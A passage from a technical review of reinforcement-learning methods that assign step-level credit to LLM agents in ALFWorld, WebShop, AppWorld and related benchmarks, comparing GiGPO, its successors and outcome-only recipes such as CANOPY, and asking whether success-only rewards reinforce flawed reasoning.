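Dividing credit may not explain all of GiGPO's gain over GRPO. GiGPO discounts the reward and GRPO, as these papers run it, does not, so a GiGPO agent has an added reason to finish quickly. That could raise success by itself when rollouts stop at 50 steps. Testing this would require running GRPO with a discounted reward, which these papers don't do. The closest test comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose own method, GAGPO, also uses the returns at recurring states. Removing the discount cut GAGPO's ALFWorld success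 from 93.5% to 82.7%. GRPO reached 70.3% in the same paper, so GAGPO kept a little over half of its lead. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from distant rewards, but it could also have occurred because going in circles no longer lowered the agent's return.

GiGPO still spreads part of the reward evenly across steps, which is odd if even spreading is the fault. Success fell substantially when Feng and colleagues removed this even share. It seems to matter less in later methods. Chen and colleagues removed it from theirs and ALFWorld success barely changed, though WebShop success fell from 74.3% to 71.8%. ALFWorld success fell from 93.5% to 88.2% when Zhu and colleagues added an even share to GAGPO. The even share probably helps GiGPO by providing a signal for steps it can't compare with anything, and interferes once a better method can assign credit to those steps.

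### Similar observations, different histories

GiGPO treats two situations as the same if their observations match, but matching observations can hide important differences. The agent sees "You arrive at coffeemachine 1" whether it is carrying a clean mug, a dirty mug or nothing. An agent with a clean mug can finish in one step, so its return will be high regardless of how good its decision was. If GiGPO compares only the latest observation, it also groups together every "Nothing happens" from one task, wherever the agent was standing.

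To measure the damage, He et al. formed stricter groups, in which steps shared both the current state and the recent history. GiGPO's advantages differed noticeably from those in the strict groups, though GRPO's differed more. They report that an attempt to train on the strict groups failed. In ALFWorld, 97% of steps shared their current state with another step, but only 52% also shared the two states before it. In WebShop, the figures were 92% and 44%.

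Their method, HGPO (hierarchy-of-groups policy optimisation), uses loose and strict groups together. It computes an advantage A_k among the steps that share the current state and the k states before it, then takes a weighted average:

$$A^{H}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}w_k A_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{k+1}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)}$$

With a history of two states, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for matching zero, one and two earlier states. Suppose an agent reaches the coffee machine with a dirty mug and turns back to the sink. Compared with all agents that reached the machine, it scores −0.8, because many of the others had clean mugs. It scores +0.3 against agents that match its last earlier state, and +1.2 against those that match the last two, because the remaining agents also had dirty mugs and most of them put theirs in the machine. The weighted average is +0.57, so training reinforces the right decision.

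In the paper's own runs with the smaller model, HGPO raised success from 90.2% to 92.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 71.5% in WebShop. With the larger model, the average gain was under one point. Showing the agent its last four turns instead of two raised GiGPO's success in ALFWorld to 93.3%, a larger gain than HGPO's. Part of the problem may therefore be how much the agent can remember. The WebShop gain did not hold when Fan and Liu ran both methods. HGPO was ahead in ALFWorld but behind in WebShop, with 65.6% against 67.6%.

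### Crediting the step that changed the odds

A good action can come just before a bad one. Suppose four agents stand at the sink with the dirty mug. Two clean it, then one puts it in the coffee machine and succeeds, while the other puts it in a cabinet and fails. The remaining two wander off and fail. Without discounting, the returns are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so GiGPO's step advantage for cleaning the mug is +1.73 for the agent that succeeds and −0.58 for the one that fails, although both took the same action at that step.

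Chen and colleagues' answer is prefix-tree grouping, or PTGPO. Starting from a shared state, it splits the rollouts by their next action, then splits each branch by the action after that, and so on. An action's credit is the average return of its branch minus that of the branch before it. The average return at the sink is 2.5, and among the rollouts that cleaned the mug it is 5, so cleaning receives +2.5 in both. At the next split, going to the coffee machine receives +5 and going to the cabinet −5. PTGPO divides these credits by the standard deviation at the sink, 4.33, which gives +0.58 for cleaning and ±1.15 for the later choice, which settled the outcome. An action's final credit is the sum of its credits from every tree that contains it, plus the rollout-level advantage.

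The total step credit for cleaning is +1.15 under both methods, so for the command alone, PTGPO mainly removes noise. PTGPO matters more for the written reasoning, which differs between rollouts. GiGPO's step advantage would discourage whatever sound reasoning led the second agent to clean the mug. The tree also assigns blame to the later mistake at the cabinet, even if no other rollout reached the state where the agent made it.

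With the smaller model, PTGPO reached a success rate of 92.6% in ALFWorld and 74.3% in WebShop, compared with 84.8% and 67.5% for GiGPO in the same paper. Much of this improvement depended on adding up the credits from different trees. When Chen and colleagues averaged them instead, ALFWorld success was 84.3%, no better than GiGPO. The size of the credit may matter as much as which steps receive it.

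Graph-based grouping, or G2PO, gets a similar result by merging all the rollouts of a task into one map. Each distinct observation is a point on the map, and each action is a line from one point to the next. Wang and colleagues give every point a value V, the average discounted return of all visits to it, and credit an action with the gain

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Cleaning the mug again earns +2.5 in both rollouts. G2PO then standardises the gains over the whole map, so an action that doubles the chance of success gets far more credit than one that saves two steps at a cabinet. GiGPO standardises within each state, so it can give both actions the same credit. G2PO also compares the values of the states reached by different actions from the same point, and keeps the rollout-level advantage. Wang and colleagues report 95.0% in ALFWorld with the smaller model, but their GRPO and GiGPO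 figures there exactly match the originally published ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues pass such gains backwards through the rollout. In GAGPO, an action's advantage before standardisation is its own gain plus a reduced share of the next action's advantage:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

With λ set to 0.8, 76% of each advantage passes to the step before. The success rate in ALFWorld was 93.5%, compared with 88.1% for GiGPO. When λ was set to 0, so that each action received only its own immediate gain, the success rate fell to 85.8%. An estimate of immediate progress was therefore not enough on its own.

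ProGPO, by Fan and Liu, combines HGPO's matched histories with credit for a gain in value. It needs the second part because strict matching leaves 44.5% of steps in ALFWorld and 33.7% in WebShop without any signal, either because nothing matches or because all the matching steps had the same return. To estimate a state's value, ProGPO pools groups with short and long histories, giving more weight to those with many samples and consistent returns. It also borrows from similar states when a group has fewer than three members. This lowers the share of steps without a signal to 33.1% and 22.3%. The paper's four sets of runs with the smaller model offer the cleanest comparison of these methods:

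| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| HGPO | 87.8% | 65.6% |
| ProGPO | 90.1% | 71.5% |

In each environment, about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO comes from GiGPO's simple comparison of actions taken from the same state. The refinements add less. The standard deviations between training runs are 1.0 to 1.3 points in ALFWorld and 2.2 to 3.0 in WebShop.

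### When no state recurs

All these methods depend on different rollouts reaching the same states. If none do, GiGPO's step advantages are all zero and it becomes GRPO. ALFWorld suits GiGPO unusually well because over 65% of distinct states recur during training. Early on, some of this recurrence comes from agents going in circles, so GiGPO learns partly from the looping it is meant to correct.

AppWorld is a harder test because each observation is whatever the agent's Python code returned, and small differences in code can produce different text. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and got 24.8% success with GRPO, 25.7% with GiGPO and 27.6% with G2PO. These percentages would fit 26, 27 and 29 successes on a set of 105 tasks. GiGPO's lead over GRPO, which is ten points or more in ALFWorld, is only 0.9 points here. That would be expected if exact matches between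 observations were rare, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

Hindsight re-weighting drops the need for an exact match. In HPO (hindsight policy optimisation), Jiang and colleagues use a second model to turn each state and action into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. They compare the points from all rollouts with those from successful ones, and look for a score v that separates the two as well as possible:

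$$\sup_{\|v\|_L\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{successes}}[v(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{all}}[v(z)]\Big)$$

Under the supremum's condition, the scores of two points can't differ by more than the distance between them, so two wordings of the same search query must score about the same. HPO standardises v to get a step-level advantage, then takes a weighted average of this and GRPO's advantage. The successes can come from the current rollouts or from a fixed set that the model produced before training. With the fixed set, training can continue even when every current rollout fails.

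With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven sets of search questions was 34.7% for GRPO, 37.5% for HPO with current successes and 39.2% for HPO with the fixed set. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the figures were 81%, 84% and 86%. The paper doesn't test ALFWorld or WebShop, or compare HPO with GiGPO. The method also rewards resemblance to success rather than contribution to it, so reopening cabinets can score well if it happens to be more common in successful rollouts.

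### When every attempt fails

Regrouping the steps doesn't help when every attempt fails. The return from every state is then 0, so the outcome reward gives GiGPO and HGPO no more training signal than it gives GRPO. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, describe how the failures can continue. The untrained model tends to take actions that change little, so its attempts fail, and the outcome reward then doesn't train it to act differently.

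Their method, CovGPO, ranks failed rollouts by how much of the environment they saw. The coverage P of a rollout is the fraction of its steps that led to an observation it had not seen before. When every reward in a group is zero and coverage varies enough, each rollout gets the advantage

$$A_i=0.3\times\frac{P_i-\operatorname{mean}(P)}{\operatorname{std}(P)}$$

and in all other cases the base method applies unchanged. Suppose eight failed rollouts last 50 steps each, and four reach 30 new observations while the other four reach 10. Coverage is 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. Every step in a rollout gets the same amount, so coverage credit brings back the even spreading that GiGPO was designed to avoid.

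Yang and colleagues report that, with the smaller model, adding CovGPO raised ALFWorld success from 86.7% to 92.2% for GiGPO and from 72.8% to 74.5% for GRPO. The baseline figures match those of Feng and colleagues to the decimal, so comparisons among the paper's own variants are better evidence. With GRPO, applying coverage to every group instead of only the failed ones lowered success to 68.3%, presumably because a short, efficient success can have lower coverage than a long, wandering failure. With GiGPO, randomly shuffling the coverage scores among failed rollouts lowered success to 78.1%, which suggests that the ranking is informative. But raising the multiplier from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered success almost as much, to 78.3%, while 0.7 gave 83.6%, so the results may vary a good deal from run to run.

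High coverage doesn't mean that an agent was close to succeeding. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed rollouts and let each rollout continue for another 25 steps. The agent with higher coverage succeeded in 11 pairs (4.47%) and the one with lower coverage in 8 (3.25%). CovGPO is better understood as encouraging exploration, much like RLVMR's reward for searching new places. It does more than divide the outcome reward, since a group of failed rollouts has no such reward to divide.

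Another option is to keep sampling until some attempts succeed and others fail. Yang and colleagues tested this with an adaptation of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards. The adaptation did not divide credit among the steps, yet it reached 84.9% in ALFWorld with the smaller model, about ten points more than GRPO with coverage credit. It required 10.5 additional hours of generation.

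## The view that the final reward is enough with wider sampling and steadier updates

In ALFWorld, sampling a task until its results differed helped GRPO more than ranking its failed rollouts did. Pu and colleagues argue that changes of this kind can be enough, because the apparent limit of outcome-only training comes from how researchers run it. In their account, researchers attempt each task too few times, so the agent learns nothing from the hard ones (**signal starvation**), and make too many updates on a small pool of tasks, so the agent's behaviour narrows (**policy drift**). Their recipe, CANOPY, still gives every step of a rollout the same credit and rewards only complete success.

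### How many attempts a hard task needs

A group teaches the agent nothing from the outcome reward if all its rollouts succeed or all fail. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ, and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is whatever remains:

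$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n)=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of mixed results, 8 attempts | Chance of mixed results, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |

If the agent solves a task one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts therefore give no training signal, while most groups of 32 give one. The formula is symmetric, so the signal also becomes rare once the agent has nearly mastered a task.

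To choose a group size, Pu and colleagues first estimate the success rate on the hardest tasks with a pilot run, then solve for n. If τ is the chance of mixed results they want, the group needs roughly

$$n\gtrsim\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. With a success rate of 5% and a target of 80%, that gives 32. With a success rate of 0.1%, the same target takes about 1,600 attempts, and if the agent never succeeds, no number is enough. Liu and colleagues' Llama agent, stuck near zero in ScienceWorld, may have been in that position. A warm-up guided by a stronger teacher is another way to get the first successes.

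An average success rate can also make the problem look easier than it is. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of the hardest tasks and never on the other half, its average is 5%, but only 48% of its groups of 32 attempts will have mixed results, compared with 81% if it succeeded 5% of the time on every task.

Small groups have a second drawback, which shows up when a hard task does produce a signal. If k of n rollouts succeed, the mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n, so GRPO's formula gives

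$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

When only one attempt in a group of n succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1) and each failed attempt's is −1/√(n − 1). In a group of eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38, so the one lucky attempt dominates the update, which also reinforces any detours it took. Pu and colleagues think earlier researchers found the hardest AppWorld tasks harmful and removed them from training because these tasks give no signal when every attempt fails, then a sudden large update when one succeeds.

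Raising the group size from eight rollouts to 32 increases a lone success's advantage from +2.65 to +5.57. But training averages over the group, so the attempt's weight in the update falls from 0.33 (2.65/8) to 0.17 (5.57/32). Lone successes also account for fewer of the mixed groups. At a success rate of 5%, their share falls from 83% with eight rollouts to 40% with 32. Pu and colleagues describe the remaining share as small, which understates it at this success rate.

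### Four causes of drift

AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and Pu and colleagues run all of them at each of 90 training steps. They trace drift under this much repetition to four causes.

One problem is that nothing holds the agent near its original behaviour. Training keeps reinforcing whatever already works on the same tasks, and the agent gradually stops trying anything else. This can be measured by entropy, which is how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs, and which is low when the model nearly always writes the same thing. The remedy is a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the default in Feng and colleagues' code.

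Reusing rollouts is another cause. When an agent is updated several times from one batch, every update after the first uses rollouts from an earlier version of the agent. CANOPY avoids this by making one update from all 2,880 rollouts (90 tasks, 32 attempts each) and then discarding them.

The third cause is how training averages the loss, the quantity it minimises. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts. A token in a 20,000-token rollout therefore counts for a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token rollout, which reduces the influence of each token in long successes where the agent recovered from errors. Pu and colleagues average over all the tokens the agent wrote in the batch, so each counts equally, but this also increases the weight of long failures.

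Finally, a reward for partial success can lead the agent to pursue whatever earns partial credit. Pu and colleagues avoid this by training on the sparse, all-or-nothing reward.

### Results on AppWorld

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, without demonstrations. They limited rollouts to 50 turns and 32,000 tokens during training, and roughly doubled both limits for the final tests. AppWorld's Test-Normal set has 168 tasks. Its Test-Challenge set adds applications absent from training.

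| Agent | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100 turns | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Trained, 50 turns | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained, 100 turns | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| Trained, 100 turns, leaderboard entry | 86.9% | 67.6% |

The leaderboard entry is a single evaluation, while the other rows average four, so 83.2% is the better estimate of the agent's performance on Test-Normal. The entry topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. The next-best trained agent in the paper's comparison started from the same base model, learned from synthetic demonstrations and scored 75.2%.

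The extra turns at test time also help the untrained model, but only raise its score on Test-Normal from 22.8% to 32.4%, so they can't account for most of the difference. Training also seems to have done more than make the agent more reliable at tasks the base model could already solve occasionally. With four attempts at each task, the untrained model solved 58.9% of Test-Normal at least once, well below what the trained agent solved in one attempt. However, four attempts are few for this comparison, and the gap would narrow with more.

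The training logs fit the starvation account. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. As the success rate on the training tasks passed 99%, most groups contained only successes, and the hardest tasks were the last to produce mixed results.

### Which changes mattered

Pu and colleagues retrained the agent six times, changing one setting each time. The table gives average success on Test-Normal with the 50-turn limit, and the agent's entropy at the end of training.

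| Change | Success | Difference | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full recipe) | 79.5% | – | 0.217 |
| Partial-credit reward | 77.7% | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 | 0.036 |

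Each row comes from one training run. Pu and colleagues estimate that randomness in testing adds an error of about half a point, but they don't estimate how much two identical training runs would differ. GRPO baselines for ALFWorld differ by 5.5 points between papers, so chance could account for much of the results in the middle rows of the table. It probably doesn't account for much of the two largest losses, but neither has a clear cause.

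The agent with groups of eight saw only a quarter as many rollouts. Its loss of 16.4 points therefore combines the effects of smaller groups and less practice, and Pu and colleagues call a comparison at equal sampling the most important check still missing. By their formula, if a task's success rate is 5%, the chance that at least one of four successive groups of eight has mixed results is 81%, the same as for one group of 32. The formula therefore supports making more attempts at hard tasks, but it doesn't show that those attempts need to be in the same group.

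The agent trained with small groups also didn't go without rewards for long. By the end, it succeeded on about 93% of its attempts at the training tasks, compared with 99.7% for the full recipe. It fell much further behind on new tasks, which the formula doesn't predict.

Splitting the batch in two gives the agent 180 updates instead of 90, and each is noisier because it averages over half as many rollouts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed the same, so a lower one might have recovered some of the lost performance. Stale data alone seems unlikely to explain the drop, since the agent changed so little between the two updates that clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens.

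Falling entropy may do harm, but it can't be the main reason for both large drops in score. The agent trained without the KL penalty and the agent trained with a split batch had almost the same entropy, yet their scores are ten points apart. The agent trained with groups of eight kept more entropy than three agents that beat it by about ten points.

With 32 attempts per task, the agent did well without partial credit. Pu and colleagues suggest that partial credit mainly makes up for small groups of attempts, but testing this would require a run with both partial credit and groups of eight, which they didn't do.

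### What the recipe costs and leaves unmeasured

CANOPY is simple but needs a lot of compute. The AppWorld run used 259,200 rollouts, 13.5 times as many as a standard run with Feng and colleagues' settings, and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs. A developer with enough compute for only eight attempts per task may get more from dividing the credit, which GiGPO does with almost no extra compute. Pu and colleagues don't compare CANOPY and GiGPO with equal compute.

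Faults in the environment software also affect results, because under an all-or-nothing reward a crash the agent didn't cause looks the same as a failed task. Pu and colleagues drop such rollouts before computing the advantages, but still count a failure if the agent caused it, for instance by writing an infinite loop. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before they stabilised the server, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. That difference is larger than any in the table of changes, and the earlier plateau could easily have been mistaken for a limit of outcome-only training. They did not record how many rollouts they dropped, so nobody can work out how much the filtering contributed.

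In the AppWorld experiment, Pu and colleagues don't measure how often the agent's code calls a function wrongly or whether its written reasoning is sound, though critics of outcome rewards complain about both. Rollouts averaged 42.5 turns during training, close to the limit of 50. Pu and colleagues don't report how many of those turns were useful, and an agent can have a high success rate while wasting many of its turns.

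### The same principles in software repair

Pu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs in real software projects, where tests check the agent's patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, average success rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger limit at test time. They removed every project in SWE-bench Verified from the training data, so the agent did not train on the same code.

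This shows that the approach also works outside AppWorld, but it is a weaker test of the theory. The only comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO with small groups might have achieved much of the same gain. The recipe also changed, to groups of 16 rollouts and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

The reward was also no longer purely all-or-nothing. An agent that crashed, ran out of time or failed to produce a usable patch received −0.2 instead of 0. If all 16 attempts fail and only one has no usable patch, that attempt's advantage is −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still provide a training signal, much as it can with the penalty for invalid actions in Feng and colleagues' code.

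### High success with groups of five

Embodied Planner-R1, the agent in *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to training on success alone. It receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no reward for correct formatting and no penalty for invalid actions. It is trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a slightly modified version that computes the probability ratio for each whole turn, including both the reasoning and the command.

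The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each rollout could last up to 30 steps. After training, the agent solved 99.29% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 96.27% in new ones (five failures in 134 tasks). In ScienceWorld, it scored 83.66% on familiar variations and 76.18% on new ones. The ScienceWorld tasks used simplifications such as instant travel between rooms and containers that are already open.

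The paper gives the ALFWorld gap as both 3.33 and 3.66 points, while the overall scores differ by 3.02. The 3.33 is an unweighted average over the six task types. The loss is small by any of these figures.

These results came from only five attempts per task, but they need not contradict Pu and colleagues, because wide sampling of each task matters when success is rare. The untrained model already solved about 31% of ALFWorld tasks. By their formula, a group of five attempts at that rate has mixed results 84% of the time, or somewhat less if the tasks vary in difficulty.

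Feng and colleagues' GRPO agent started from the same model and reached only 77.6% in ALFWorld, with eight attempts per task. The reward is unlikely to explain the twenty-point gap between it and Embodied Planner-R1, because both agents earned nearly all of their reward from final success. But Embodied Planner-R1 was given its whole history instead of the last two turns, and each training step used 640 rollouts instead of 128. Its prompt also included warnings about common mistakes. The paper doesn't test these differences separately, and any of them could account for part of the gap without involving credit assignment.

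Invalid actions nearly vanished during training even though nothing penalised them directly. In ScienceWorld this took about 50 training steps, while the average rollout shortened from 20 steps to 12.5. The agent had only 30 steps, so avoiding invalid actions left more of them for the task, which may explain the fall. The prompt's list of permitted commands can't explain it, because the list was there from the start.

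The paper includes one case study of reasoning. CDs in ALFWorld are often on dining tables, where most people wouldn't look. When asked where a CD was likely to be, the trained agent answered correctly, while an agent fine-tuned on demonstrations relied on common sense. This suggests that the trained agent had learned something true about its environment, but one question isn't enough to show whether its reasoning is generally sound.

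### Starting with short rollouts

Long rollouts can destabilise training if the agent isn't ready for them. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of ten turns, the agent improved quickly and then collapsed into redundant activity. With a limit of five, training was stable but success soon levelled off. The paper's schedule, ScalingInter-RL, raises the limit from five turns to eight after about 100 training steps, and to ten after about 100 more.

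They tested the schedule in five environments, including WebArena, which imitates real websites, and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained, no schedule | Trained, with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

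Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement. The schedule helps everywhere, but only by about two tasks each in WebArena and TextCraft. Its details don't seem to matter much. In the version of *AgentGym-RL* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, seven schedules scored between 36.8% and 39.1% on the search questions, all better than no schedule.

The ScienceWorld agent began at 1.5% and passed 50% without demonstrations, whereas Liu and colleagues' Llama agent never started to improve. An agent with a low average may still succeed on a few easy tasks, and those successes may be enough for learning to start.

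In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to start with short tasks. They chained simple maths problems together so that each answer fed into the next, and rewarded only the final answer. A model that gets each link right half the time completes a chain of five about 3% of the time. If it first trains on shorter chains until it gets each of the first four links right 95% of the time, it completes the chain 41% of the time, even with the fifth link still at 50%. Under the paper's assumptions, lengthening the chains gradually makes the number of attempts needed grow polynomially with chain length instead of exponentially. Training on five-link chains from the start gave a 3-billion-parameter model no useful improvement on long chains, while the gradual approach raised its accuracy on them from 3.6% to 9.8%.

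The analogy with agents is loose because Motwani and colleagues shorten the problem, while Xi and colleagues reduce only the number of steps allowed. A chore that takes 12 steps is impossible with a limit of ten, so a short limit can create groups in which every attempt fails. Its benefit has to come from the easier tasks, where an agent that wanders can run out of steps and fail.

After training with the schedule, Xi and colleagues still found WebArena rollouts in which the agent reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled to no purpose.

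In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) let the turn limit fall as well as rise. They set a target ten turns above the length within which 90% of recent successes finished, then move the current limit a tenth of the way towards it. If the limit is 50 and 90% of recent successes took no more than 20 turns, the target is 30 and the next limit is 48. On AppWorld with Qwen2.5-14B and an all-or-nothing reward, the success rate was 65.8% with a fixed limit of 50, 67.5% with a steadily rising limit and 77.9% with the adaptive one.

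Those results come from single runs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, where Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained three times, the figures were 31.1%, 36.2% and 39.5%, with standard deviations of two to three points. The method also seems fragile. Adding 15 turns instead of ten cut the smaller model's success to 25.9%, and adding 20 gave 33.1%.

They used no KL penalty, although Pu and colleagues consider one important for AppWorld. The results may still be compatible. If the training batches of 16 tasks came from the usual pool of 90, each task came up about 36 times. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the agent without the penalty did about as well as the agent with it until each task had come up about 70 times.

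The fixed-limit result may be the best support for the idea that the success of outcome-only training depends on how people run it. Plain GRPO reached 65.8% on AppWorld here, while Wang, Song and colleagues reported 24.8% with a model of the same size. The two setups differ in more than one way, including a limit of 50 turns against 30, so no single choice explains the 41-point gap. Still, the best method of dividing credit in Wang, Song and colleagues' experiment added less than three points.

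## Whether rewarding success reinforces flawed reasoning

An agent trained on success alone can solve most of its tasks and still reason badly along the way. RLVMR's designers worried about this, and their worry combines three claims:

- One update can reinforce a bad step.
- Training reinforces bad steps on average.
- Reasoning decays because the reward depends only on what the agent's actions achieve.

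A single update can reinforce a bad step, since all twelve actions in the mug rollout got +1.73, including the wasted ones. The policy gradient describes the average effect of updates. Whether reasoning decays has to be tested experimentally, and the results conflict.

The dispute began with mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps on word problems, and Lightman and colleagues took up step-level feedback in 2023. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, summarise the 2022 result: training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced the errors. (RLVR, in this and other titles, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means an outcome reward that a program checks.)

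### What happens to an idle step

Suppose that in a certain state the agent takes a certain step with probability p. Let ℓ be the step's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Each time the agent reaches that state, the effect of raising the logit on the chance of success is

$$\frac{\partial P(\text{success})}{\partial \ell}=p(1-p)\Big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{step})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{another step})\Big]$$

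In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) derive an expression of this form for a model choosing passages from a document, and the same algebra applies to an agent choosing an action. On average, training reinforces a step in proportion to how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose the agent goes to the sink half the time, and succeeds 40% of the time when it goes and 10% when it doesn't. The average reinforcement for going is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1), or +0.075. If the agent succeeds equally often whether or not it checks its inventory, the average reinforcement for checking is zero.

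Training doesn't make an idle step late in the task more likely just because the agent is close to success. An agent holding a clean mug beside the coffee machine will probably succeed, so an inventory check at that point usually gets a positive advantage, but so does every other action the agent might take there. Because the probabilities of these actions must add up to one, pushing them all up equally leaves them unchanged.

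If two of eight rollouts succeed and an idle step occurs once in every rollout, the pushes on that step cancel. If the step instead has a 50% chance of occurring in each rollout, regardless of the result, the total push still averages zero, but its standard deviation is √(8 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.41. A single group typically pushes an idle step up or down by almost as much as one successful rollout would.

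Real effects build up faster than this noise. If the step lowered the chance of success by ten percentage points, it would lose about 0.46 per group on average, and the accumulated loss would match the typical noise after about nine groups. If it lowered the chance by one point, that would take about 940 groups, or about 60 iterations at 16 groups per iteration, even if the same choice came up in every group. A step with no effect can drift in either direction, and the outcome reward does not reverse the drift.

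An idle step is more likely to push an attempt past the step limit when the agent usually finishes close to it. With a limit of 50 steps, if 2% of attempts would succeed exactly on step 50, adding one idle step to every attempt lowers the success rate by two percentage points. If the agent nearly always finishes by step 20, the extra step almost never causes a failure, so training barely discourages it.

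So training doesn't reinforce harmful steps on average, but it can be slow to remove them. Removal is slowest for the most common habits because of the factor p(1 − p). A habit that lowers success by 20 points gets a push of −0.05 if the agent follows it half the time, but only −0.004 if it follows it 98% of the time.

The average can also be misleading when good attempts are rare. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model with one right and one wrong way to solve a problem. With limited samples, training can settle on the wrong way before the right one has appeared often enough. Groups of failed attempts don't directly reward the wrong way, but all tasks share the same parameters, so updates from other tasks can make the language model more certain of what it already does.

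### When sound reasoning wins

Training reinforces the agent's written reasoning together with its command, so a similar argument applies. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove it for GRPO. Suppose a fraction q of attempts contain sound reasoning, meaning reasoning that is logically accurate and complete. These attempts succeed with probability α, and the others succeed with probability β. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the average advantages are

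$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}]=-\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Sound reasoning gains if α is greater than β. The proof assumes a large group, but a small group only adds noise and doesn't change the signs. In each row below, a fifth of the attempts are sound and a quarter of all attempts succeed.

| Success with sound reasoning | Success with unsound reasoning | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
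|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15% | +0.92 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | −0.46 | +0.12 |

Wen and colleagues accept that the case in the last row can happen. Before reinforcement learning, a model may have picked up false associations that happen to give the right answer, and training would then strengthen them. In an agent, careful reasoning could also succeed less often than flawed reasoning if it led to so much checking that the agent ran out of steps.

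The case in the middle row may be common among agents. In a maths problem, the written calculation often determines the answer, but in ALFWorld the game receives only the command, and in Feng and colleagues' prompt the agent doesn't see its earlier reasoning on later turns. If the agent opens the fridge in one attempt because coffee goes stale, and in another because it has ruled out the cabinets, its chance of success from then on is the same. The reward can favour the better reasoning only through the better commands it leads to in other situations. This requires varied tasks, and it doesn't discourage false remarks that never affect a command.

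### The evidence from mathematics

To test their theorem, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't count lucky answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Theirs, CoT-Pass@K, also requires sound reasoning (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). If D of G attempts have both a correct answer and approved reasoning,

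$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. With K = 2, Pass@K is 79% and CoT-Pass@K is 25%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each solution several times. On two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew when only the final answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and absent on another set that included many physics problems.

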